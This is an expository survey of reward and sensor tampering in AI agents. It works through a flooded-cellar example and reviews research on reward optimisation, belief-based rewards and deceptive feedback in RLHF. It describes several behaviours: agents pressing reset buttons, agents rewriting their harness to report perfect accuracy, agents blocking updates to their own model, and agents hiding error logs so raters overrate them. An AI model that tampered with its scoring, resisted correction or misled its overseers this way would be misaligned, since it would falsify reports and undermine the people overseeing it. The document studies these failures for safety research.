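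The two assumptions also depend on each other. In the cellar example, suppose the agent must give up one hour's honest reward, 0.8 points, to run a test that would let it earn an extra 0.2 points an hour if the proximal model is right. If the agent gives that model a probability of 1 percent, the test is worthwhile when 0.01 × 0.2 × *H* exceeds 0.8, where *H* is the horizon in hours. The horizon must then be longer than 400 hours, or about 17 days. If the agent gives the model one chance in a million, the horizon must be longer than 450 years. A bias toward the distal model therefore protects the owner only if the bias is very strong or the horizon is fairly short.

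Designers could also make an agent that violates the second assumption. Cohen has designed one in theory, though he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen makes deliberately optimistic estimates of how often the assumptions will fail for very advanced agents whose developers do nothing to avoid them. He gives a 40 percent chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40 percent of these agents, a 30 percent chance that the fourth fails for at least 30 percent, and a 25 percent chance that the third fails for at least 35 percent. He sees a 10 percent chance that every one of these agents violates at least one assumption. These figures are one researcher's judgment of where the argument is weakest.

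Cohen doubts that the argument applies to less capable agents. If an agent cannot stop people from switching it off, tampering that anyone can detect is a bad way to collect reward over the long run. But this restrains only an agent that looks that far ahead. An agent that cares only about the next few hours could tamper because the owner will not visit the cellar until Saturday.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

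Cohen's agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it predicts. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training will not usually produce such an agent. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

In his main example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the AI's action, and these were probably about trash and cans rather than the button. The AI may later learn that the button causes the reward, but this does not give it a reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any motive to do so. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to do so again, and less trash would end up in the can.

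Turner also rejects two common arguments for the opposite view. The first is based on theorems showing that a learning algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest reward. He answers that these theorems assume an agent that explores far more than any real one could, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The second is that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim, and that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it, such as a clean room.

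Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only by treating the score as evidence of what it should be doing, forming hypotheses about what raises the score, and acting on them. He regards this as deliberately pursuing reward, whatever one calls it. He agrees that an agent trained only on chess might simply "want" to win, but he would describe that agent as convinced of the distal model, and he thinks developers should ask why it is so sure.

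The video games show that a capable agent may need to learn from its score, but not that it would tamper with the score. Someone entering an unfamiliar tournament can work out the rules from the results table without wanting to alter the table. Cohen can rule out the same behavior in an AI system only by assuming that the agent plans to maximize the signal itself, and Turner disputes that assumption.

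The two positions are closer than they appear. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward rewarded actions without learning a model of the world, whereas Cohen's argument concerns agents that plan with a learned model. Turner also expects agents to have some secondary interest in reward, and suggests that training on many tasks could strengthen it, because the tasks have reward in common. He quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

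They also agree that if an agent happens to press the button while exploring, training will make it more likely to press it again, whatever its goals were. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what pressing it would do.

### Agents that could reset their own reward

Two experiments from late 2026 put the button within reach from the start. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents with PPO, one of the policy-gradient methods named in Turner's note. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 point, and is higher the sooner the agent arrives.

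Metoyer added a bonus modeled on biological drives such as hunger. The agent has three artificial needs: new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slowly, and falls when the matching event occurs. The agent's drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. The bonus at each step equals the fall in the drive, so the total bonus over an episode is the starting drive minus the final drive. This total can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does.

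In half of the comparison, one action that normally does nothing instead reset all three needs to zero. This is a simple form of sensor tampering, because it changes the reward function's input but not the function itself.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) instead used an automated search to find the bonus. The search tried many combinations of drives and kept those that helped agents learn. The reset action was absent during the search. Metoyer then retrained agents on the selected bonus, with and without the reset action.

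| Task and bonus | Runs solved without the reset action | Runs solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, bonus designed by hand | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor, bonus designed by hand | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, bonus found by search | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Unlike the agent in the cellar calculation, these agents could both tamper and solve the task. Pressing reset takes one step and gives a reward of 0.75, and the agent can then walk to the goal for nearly one point more. On each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, the best route Metoyer checked that solved the task returned at least 1.46 with later rewards discounted, while an agent that never solves the task can get at most 0.75. The best policy would have pressed reset once or twice and then reached the goal. The reward still favored solving the task, so the failure was in the learning procedure.

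With the hand-designed bonus and slowly growing needs, the agents pressed the reset button on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less often than if they had chosen evenly among their seven actions. Their choices were nearly random overall. They collected almost the entire bonus and picked up the key in most episodes, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. They behaved like neither Cohen's efficient reward maximizer nor Turner's agent that learns to care about the task, but they were far too simple to test either view of advanced systems.

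Part of the explanation may be that a reset removes the bonus for useful steps, since picking up a key cannot relieve a need that is already at zero. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in one DoorKey comparison agents with no bonus solved 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the bonus and the reset action solved 1 of 20.

A small penalty for tampering fixed the problem in the same setting. When Metoyer subtracted 0.01 points per press, the agent solved 3 of 20 runs, and at 0.1 points it solved all 20. The owner of a real sensor can penalize only tampering that some other instrument detects. The result for the searched bonus shows a risk of selecting rewards by how well they perform, because the search could not select against an exploit that was absent from its test environments.

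### Tampering by current AI systems

Larger systems now have access to the code that scores them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness. The harness is the software that runs a language model on tasks, measures the results and decides which version to keep. In one illustration, a mostly harmless rewrite includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves the score.

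A language model audited the published records of five such systems. The share of rewrites it flagged for tampering ranged from 18 percent to 85 percent across the systems. Flagged changes often persisted in the ancestry of the best-scoring agent, as expected if false scores help a version survive selection.

These rates are estimates. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6 percent of harmless edits, so a rewrite with many edits is more likely to cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also define tampering broadly, including missing records and access to forbidden files, regardless of the agent's intent.

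## Attaching the reward to the agent's model of the world

Pinning the float or taping a photograph over the lens raises the agent's reward because the reward function gets its input from the float and the camera. An agent that plans ahead also has a model of its world, which it uses to estimate conditions it cannot currently observe. Hibbard proposed that the agent compute its reward from those estimates. He drew the idea from his concern for his dogs. He could not see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film on television would change what he saw and heard, but not his judgment of how the dogs were.

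### From a history to a utility

Hibbard's agent works in five steps:

1. It learns a model. During a training period, the agent explores and searches for the program that best explains its history of actions and observations. Each candidate's score is the probability it gives to the history, multiplied by 2 to the power of minus its length, so the shorter of two equally good explanations wins.
2. It finds what the designer cares about. The designer cannot name the variable in advance, because the model does not exist yet. The designer instead supplies a specification, such as a description or some images, and a matching procedure looks for a variable that fits.
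3. It infers the hidden state. Given the history *h*, the model assigns a probability *P*(*z* | *h*) to each possible history *z* of the hidden variables.
4. It computes utility as the average over those possibilities, *u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*) · *u*(*h*, *z*).
5. It plans, choosing the action that leads to the highest total utility in the futures its model predicts.

The history has to include the agent's actions, because a picture of a dry floor can look just like a picture of a photograph of a dry floor. A record of the agent taping up the photograph makes it possible to distinguish the two.

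Suppose the cellar's agent believes with probability 0.5 that the floor is dry, and its utility equals that belief. The camera program reports the floor's condition correctly 95 percent of the time, whether the floor is dry or wet. After an honest "dry" picture, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(dry | picture) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

If the agent knows that it has taped a photograph of a dry floor over the lens, it expects a "dry" picture in either case, so both 0.95 and 0.05 become 1:

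*P*(dry | picture) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

A reward based on the picture would have been a full point both times. The belief-based reward is 0.5 for the fake, the same as before the agent touched the tape.

The agent need not be certain that the tape will hold. Suppose its model gives the tape a 60 percent chance of staying up. It then expects a "dry" picture with probability 0.8, which would raise its belief to about 0.61, and a "wet" picture with probability 0.2, which would lower it to 0.05. The weighted average is still 0.5. In general, an agent's possible beliefs after an observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, average to its current belief. A consistent planner therefore cannot expect to raise its belief by changing only what the camera shows, though it can expect to raise it by pumping.

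For the same reason, an accurate look earns no reward by itself, and its value comes from the decisions it improves. Suppose an hour of pumping certainly dries the floor but lowers the reward by 0.3 points. With the lens covered, the agent does best by pumping every hour, which earns 0.7 points an hour. With a clear lens, it can pump after a "wet" picture and rest after a "dry" one, which earns an average of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.825 points an hour. Covering the lens would therefore reduce its average reward by 0.125 points an hour.

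One of Hibbard's two worked examples has the same structure. A hidden variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the variable's next value, and it can overwrite its own observation of the variable, as with a delusion box. An agent that only watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and on half of the rest, averaging 0.875, while one that keeps overwriting averages 0.5. The agent can also discover that the hidden variable is distinct from its observation. When it stops overwriting, it observes the old value again, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

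Hibbard gives these examples rather than a general proof, and he notes an exception. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs its sensors, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by covering the lens.

The protection also depends on the planning in step 5. Suppose a developer uses the belief only as a training signal for a policy that learns by trial and error. The model still gives the tape a 60 percent chance of holding, but the tape always holds. Every time the agent tapes the lens, its reward rises from 0.5 to 0.61, so training makes taping more common. The agent learns to exploit the model's error, just as it could exploit the camera's blind spot.

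### Rewarding the history or the belief

Everitt and colleagues compare Hibbard's approach with a *history-based reward*, which may depend on everything the agent has done and observed. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, then some history-based reward avoids the sensor-tampering problem, because the reward function can give reward only while the agent's history matches that policy. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, such a function rewards the agent for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping.

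This proves that a suitable reward exists but doesn't help anyone find it. An owner who could write down the right pump speed and valve position for every situation would program them directly. The owner wants a reward that depends on whether the floor is dry and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to dry it.

A belief-based reward takes the agent's belief, which is a summary of the history, as its input. The belief may be a list of probabilities, as in the cellar, or the internal state of a neural network. It cannot contain more information than the history, so a history-based reward could do anything that a belief-based one can. But the belief is more compact than the history and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

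Even with the original float and camera, this can be a large improvement on the hourly program. Neither cue reveals water behind the shelves, but the agent knows that it turned the valve toward the back corner and ran the pump for an hour. If its model includes the floor channel, it will conclude from those actions that the corner is wet.

### When the agent has a reason to protect its model, or to damage it

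Moving the reward into the model gives the agent something new to tamper with. If each hour's reward came from the agent's model at that hour, the agent could earn full reward by damaging the model so that it always assigned probability 1 to a dry floor.

Everitt and colleagues analyze a remedy in which the agent evaluates every future situation with its current model. A damaged model would lead to bad pumping later, and the current model predicts the resulting wet floor, so the agent no longer gains by damaging its model. Hibbard proves a similar result for the utility function. An agent that uses its current utility function to judge changes to that function will not make them, provided that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program and that it changes itself only when doing so brings a strict gain.

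But the agent may now resist legitimate changes to its model. Suppose the present model omits a spring under the back corner, and the owner plans an update that adds it. According to the present model, the corner is dry and the updated agent will waste 100 hours pumping it, losing 0.3 points an hour. Blocking the update therefore appears to be worth 30 points.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time inconsistency, the change in what the agent pursues from one time to the next. A *TI-ignoring* agent instead plans as if it would use its present model to choose all its future actions, even though the new model will take over on Monday. Its plans don't include the wasted pumping, so it has no reason to block the update.

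This result requires that the reward function stay fixed and that the model be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an inspector read the model and acted on its contents, the agent could have a reason to edit it to influence the inspector. A TI-ignoring agent also has no incentive to protect its model from accidents, so the owner has to do that.

An update to the model can also change what its numbers represent. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one model represents 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that depends on the first number would favor the opposite behavior after a switch between these models, although nothing in the world had changed. Whoever updates the model therefore has to check the reward function against the new version.

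### Reading the belief

A belief-based reward works only if the reward function interprets the belief correctly. Otherwise the agent can look for beliefs that the function misreads. When the belief is a list of thousands of activations in a neural network, the function that reads it is probably another trained classifier, which can also make errors.

Commenters under *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* discuss an agent that should make as many diamonds as possible. An agent that optimized hard against an imperfect diamond classifier might fill the world with objects that the classifier accepted but no person would call diamonds. One commenter compares this problem to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to give the wrong label. The commenter is fairly hopeful, because researchers have made classifiers more robust, and suggests tracking the classifier's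 uncertainty. Turner doubts that a learned representation would separate diamonds from other objects cleanly enough.

The belief must also contain the relevant fact. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. Their rocks-and-diamonds agent meets this condition because it can remove the fake diamonds from its view and then see the real ones. If nobody ever looks behind the shelves and no sensor responds to the water there, training does not encourage the model to represent that water.

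They suggest that the reward function could give a reward only when the task is clearly complete, so that the agent has a reason to make its success visible. But such a rule can also discourage the agent from looking. Suppose the agent gets one point if its belief that the floor is dry is at least 0.9, and nothing otherwise. At a belief of 0.5, it gains by looking, since it has an even chance of seeing a "dry" picture, which would raise its belief to 0.95. At a belief of 0.92, it already has the point. Looking would produce a "wet" picture about 12 percent of the time, which would lower its belief to 0.38, so its expected reward would fall from 1 to 0.88. Making the reward proportional to the belief removes this incentive not to look, but the agent then gets 0.5 points even when it has no idea whether the floor is dry.

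### Pointing at something in another model

Hibbard's second step assumes that the agent's model contains a variable that fits the designer's specification. He accepts that it may not, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the difficulty is more fundamental, because what people care about depends on latent variables in their own models of the world. They care mostly about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They also want those variables to actually have good values, whatever they believe. For example, someone can hope that a missing friend is living happily even if they may never find out whether it's true.

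These two features are hard to combine because a variable in a person's model may not correspond to anything outside the model. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system that adopts this person's model will predict the world badly, but a better model would have no variable for the ghosts' happiness. The pointers problem is to specify which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables a person cares about, and what "correspond" means.

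The cellar's owner has a milder version of this problem. "Dry" may be a single yes-or-no fact in the owner's mind, while the agent's model contains the thickness of the water film and the moisture in the concrete at 200 points. On ordinary days, several functions of those 400 numbers match the owner's judgment. They give different results if the agent lays a plastic sheet over damp concrete. The surface is then dry but the concrete underneath is soaked, and the owner may never have considered which of the two mattered.

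In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski uses depression as the example instead of ghosts. People talk about depression as one underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models the separate problems in detail and has no variable called "depression". It should neither persuade people that their depression is gone nor give up its better model.

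Demski proposes that people should have good reason, by their own standards, to think that the system's estimate tracks the truth. In lens model terms, they should expect it to have high achievement. A high correlation with their own opinion would be the wrong target, because the system could produce it by misleading them. People can meet this standard without understanding the system's model, just as a patient can trust a distinguished psychiatrist's judgment of depression above their own, but they must be able to judge how the system forms its estimates. Demski leaves open what people should do when a concept as central to their values as the ghosts turns out to refer to nothing.

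### Goals that outlive a model

An agent faces the same problem on its own whenever it replaces its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal loses its meaning. One solution is to define the goal in terms of sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the input is only a proxy, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

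De Blanc instead translates the goal. If *U* assigns a utility to each state of the old model, and *φ* maps each state of the new model to states of the old one, then *U*(*φ*(*s*)) gives a utility to every new state *s*. The map may be probabilistic. He chooses it, along with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can approximate the other's predictions. Translating a state from the new model into the old, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensory inputs.

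He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new middle position with the two old inner positions at about 50 percent each. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope.

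The translation is easy here because the agent can see the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give utility 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the third. Whether 0.5 is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent there, which the map doesn't include. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes variables that can always be translated from one agent's model into another's. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy *mediation*, which means that once its value is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever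 he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, since a sample from any part of the container has the same temperature.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observable determines it alone. Redundancy is sufficient because any variable that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ must carry all the information they share. The results also hold approximately when the conditions do.

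The theorem applies better to some facts about the cellar than to others. In a deep flood the water is the same height everywhere, so a measurement at either the front or the back is enough to determine the level. Any other model that predicts both measurements and explains their connection must contain the water level in some form. If there is water only in the back corner, the front measurement doesn't detect it, so the redundancy condition fails and the theorem no longer guarantees that another model will represent the water. The theorem therefore helps least with hidden conditions, where the owner most needs the agent's belief. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) also criticizes the work on natural latents for having too few concrete examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

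### What makes a variable about the floor

Suppose the owner finds a variable in the agent's model that is high when the floor is dry. The picture normally shows a dry floor at the same times, so the variable could represent either the floor or the picture. If it represents the picture, a reward attached to it is still based on observations.

Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* introduces it with the crude theory that a mental state is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause thoughts of cows, but so do cow-shaped images on the retina, so the theory cannot explain why the thought is about the cow rather than the image. Many philosophers refine this theory by saying that a state is about what some mechanism has the biological function of detecting. The problem remains, because a toad's visual system evolved to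 respond to worms by responding to worm-shaped images.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts an example from Fred Dretske. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. The bacteria have made a mistake if the state of their magnets means "less oxygen this way", but not if it means "magnetic north this way". Dretske concluded that nothing determines which meaning is right for an organism with only one way of detecting something. The same would be true of a model that learned about water from the float alone.

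When an organism can detect the same object in several ways, its internal state can be about the object rather than any one sensory cue. Garson says Peter Schulte explains this by perceptual constancy. If one internal state tracks the size of a ball as its retinal image grows and shrinks, the ball is a good candidate for what the state is about, and no single image is. Garson prefers an older explanation from Dretske, which covers any set of cues, including cues from different senses. On Dretske's view, if a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, its internal state is about neither the sight nor the sound, so it must be about the snake.

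Both answers face the objection that the state might be about a long disjunction, "this image or that image or that sound". Schulte replies that we should prefer the least disjunctive cause, which Garson considers ad hoc. Dretske replies that an animal able to learn new signs, such as the snake's smell, has no fixed list of cues for its state to be about. Barry Loewer objected that the list stops growing when the animal dies. For a neural network, it stops growing when training ends. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends Schulte's version against Garson, and the dispute continues. Both versions lead the designer to examine whether the variable keeps tracking the object when the cues change.

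Ruth Millikan instead considers what the systems that use an internal state need from it. A frog's feeding system needs food, which suggests that the state guiding it is about food rather than retinal images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may not exclude the images, since a frog also needs light from the fly to catch it. On Millikan's approach, if a trained agent's reward came from the picture during training, the agent needed the right picture to succeed, and a variable shaped by that success may be about the picture too.

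These theories started with evolved animals, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to extend them to machines. On Shea's account, internal states can also get their content from learning and design, if they reliably help guide successful behavior.

### A two-way test

The constancy answer suggests a two-part experiment. The owner first changes the cues but not the floor. If the variable is about the floor, its value should stay roughly the same. The owner then changes the floor while keeping the suspect cue fixed, and the value should change.

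For the second half, the owner must hold only the suspect cue fixed and leave the agent some other way to find out how wet the floor is. A belief depends only on the history, so if every cue stayed the same, the belief would too, however wet the floor became.

Suppose the agent has the camera, which is right 95 percent of the time, and a moisture strip, which is right 90 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, and the agent's prior belief is 0.5. The owner tapes photographs over the lens and tells the agent. The table shows how three candidate variables would respond if the strip read correctly each time.

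| Floor | Picture | Follows the picture only | Combines both cues, ignores the tape | Combines both cues, allows for the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | real, shows dry | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dry | photograph of a wet floor | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Wet | photograph of a dry floor | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The first variable fails both halves of the test. The second moves in the right direction, but far too much in one half and too little in the other. An agent whose reward depended on it could still gain by taping the lens. Only the third is a suitable place to attach a reward. An ordinary accuracy test might not have distinguished the second from the third, because both give 0.99 when nobody has interfered with the camera.

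The owner has to tell the agent about the tape because even a variable that represents the floor can be wrong, since an agent that doesn't know about the photograph should trust it to some extent. The owner could instead test the agent without warning and check how the variable changes once the agent learns of the tape. If the variable represents the floor, the agent should revise its estimates for the hours that have already passed, but if it represents the picture, those estimates need no correction.

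A variable can also pass the test by combining a fixed list of sensors well, which is the disjunction objection in practice. Dretske's reply suggests a harder test. The owner installs a new kind of sensor, such as a humidity gauge, and lets the agent learn how the gauge's readings relate to those of the other sensors. To pass, the variable should start responding to the gauge without any new training on the reward. Finding such a variable inside a large network is a separate problem, discussed further under methods for detecting tampering.

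Passing the test shows that the variable is about the floor, but not which property of the floor it represents. Garson treats this question as separate from the distality problem, because philosophers who agree that the toad's state is about the worm still disagree over whether it represents a worm, a snack or a small moving object. The owner can narrow down the candidate properties by changing some of them while keeping others the same, for instance by laying the plastic sheet over damp concrete and checking whether the variable rises.

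## Learning the true reward from partial or corrupted feedback

A designer who has found the right variable in the agent's model still has to decide how much reward each value of that variable should get. Developers usually learn this from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict how people choose between pairs of attempts at a task. But raters, like the agent, rely on observations. They judge what happened from a log, a video or a chat, and when they misjudge it, the reward model learns their mistake.

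### Raters who score what they believe happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start with a rater who sees everything. If two attempts have true returns *G* and *G*′ (a return is the total reward over an attempt), the rater prefers the first with probability

σ(*β*(*G* − *G*′)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here *β* measures how consistently the rater picks the better attempt. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so enough comparisons reveal every difference, and these differences determine which policy is best.

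Now suppose the rater sees only the observations *o*. The rater assigns a probability *B*(*s* | *o*) to each history *s* that could have produced them, and compares the average returns under that belief. A standard algorithm treats these comparisons as if the rater had seen everything. If comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, the algorithm learns to favor whichever policy looks best to the rater.

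For example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log afterward. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the agent works honestly, it succeeds in 60 percent of runs, and the log shows errors in the rest. Instead, it can take a shortcut that succeeds in only 30 percent of runs and redirect all error messages away from the log. The rater scores any log without errors 0.9 and any log with errors 0.

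| | Honest run | Run that hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Share of clean logs | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Rater's average score | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.63 |
| Average underestimate | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Training on these scores favors hiding errors, which succeeds half as often.

A careful rater could still give a clean log a score of 0.9, which is exactly right if one run in 11 hides its errors. On average, the ten honest runs produce six clean logs, all from successful runs. The eleventh run also produces a clean log but has only a 0.3 chance of success, so the seven clean logs represent 6.3 successes, or 90 percent. Training then makes hiding more common, and once every run hides its errors, only 30 percent of clean logs come from successful runs.

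A more suspicious rater would not solve the problem either. If clean logs get a score of *c*, honest runs average 0.6*c* and hiding runs average *c*, so hiding scores higher at any *c* above zero. A message that appears only after a success would help more. The hiding run would produce the message 30 percent of the time and silence 70 percent of the time. If the rater gives silence a score of *q*, hiding averages 0.3 + 0.7*q*, which is below the honest run's 0.6 as long as *q* is less than about 0.43. Lang and colleagues' example has such a message, so a suspicious rater can make hiding errors score lower than honesty in that case.

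### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The last two rows of the table explain the rater's scores. Write *J* for a policy's true average return and *J*ₒᵦₛ for its average return in the rater's eyes. The overestimation error *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the rater scores attempts too high, counting zero for the others, and *E*⁻ is the same for scores that are too low. Then

*J*ₒᵦₛ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

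For the run that hides errors, this gives 0.30 + 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.90.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a higher *E*⁺ than the reference and also looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy has a lower *E*⁻ than the reference but a worse true return.

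Their theorem applies when no policy both looks best and is truly best. The policy that looks best must then show at least one of the two failures. Compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher *J*ₒᵦₛ and a lower *J*, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be higher. This requires a higher *E*⁺ or a lower *E*⁻. A higher *E*⁺ is deceptive inflation, because the policy also looks better, and a lower *E*⁻ is overjustification, because its true return is worse.

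Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. Suppose a program prints nothing when it installs a package correctly, and every installation succeeds. A quiet installation is worth 1, but the rater gives its silent log only 0.5. The agent can switch on detailed output, which proves the success but takes the rater time to read, lowering the installation's value to 0.8. The rater gives this version 0.8, so training teaches the agent to switch on detailed output. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

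Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. The run that hides errors also meets the definition of overjustification, since its *E*⁻ is 0.03 rather than 0.06, but its *E*⁻ is lower only because it has fewer successes for the rater to underrate.

Both failures depend on the rater not knowing how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would rate a clean log at 1 if it came from the honest agent and at 0.3 if it came from the other, so *J*ₒᵦₛ would equal *J*. Real raters rarely have this knowledge, especially while training is changing the policy.

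### What stays unknown when the rater's beliefs are known

A designer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them. In the log example, the rater's belief about a clean log is 6/7 for an honest success, 0.3/7 for a success by the shortcut, and 0.7/7 for a hidden failure. Let these three outcomes be worth *a*, *b* and *c*, and let an open failure be worth 0. Comparing clean logs with error logs then reveals only that

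(6*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.7*c*)/7 = 0.9.

The true values, *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, satisfy this equation. The values *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.9 also satisfy it, but they make a hidden failure worth as much as a success. An agent trained on the second set would hide its errors every time, even though the designer had modeled the rater perfectly.

Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined about the return function the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the return function that averages to zero under each belief the rater might form and that some reward on individual states could produce. The second condition narrows the possibilities because a state must have the same reward in every attempt that passes through it. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can choose between return functions that differ only by the ambiguity. Some of these functions lead to worse policies than ignoring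 the rater's beliefs would.

They tested the correction with simulated raters on two installation tasks, each with two settings. The standard method found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They prove that sufficiently small errors in the designer's account of the beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns when there is no ambiguity.

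In the log example, the designer would learn that *c* = 0 if the rater also sometimes compared an open failure with one they knew the agent had hidden. If both kinds of success are worth the same, the equation then gives *a* = *b* = 1.

### Modeling beliefs through features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole, because no real rater assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Each attempt has a list of true feature strengths, *λ*, and each observation has a list of strengths that the rater believes are present, *ε*. Another list, *w*, gives the value of one unit of each feature. The true return is found by multiplying each strength in *λ* by its value in *w* and adding the results. The rater's score is calculated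 the same way, with *ε* in place of *λ*.

The designer first finds values *w* that turn the features the rater believed were present into the rater's scores, then applies those values to the true features. For the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, the method would attribute the raters' approval to holding the object, which they believed they saw.

Lang and Forré give an example about code that also shows how the method can fail. Suppose a rater scores several programs, misses a security hole in one, and notices none in the others. The feedback then doesn't show how a hole should affect a program's score, so a return function that rewards security holes fits it as well as the true one. Adding a program whose hole the rater notices resolves this. If the rater gives 2 points to a valid program that seems safe and −3 to a valid program with an obvious hole, a hole lowers the score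 by 5. The designer can then correct the score of the program with the missed hole from 2 to −3, even though the rater still misses that hole.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that some observation would lead the rater to believe in. In particular, raters must sometimes notice each kind of harm the agent can do, though they need not notice it every time.

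The method is hard to apply because the designer must know which features matter, how strongly each is present in any attempt, and how strongly the rater believes it is present. Measuring how strongly the features are present is the hardest part, because anyone who can do so already has most of the information the raters lack. The owner of the cellar could not use the method to find water behind the shelves, since no instrument there detects it. A developer who has the complete record of a run, when raters read only a summary, is better placed to use it.

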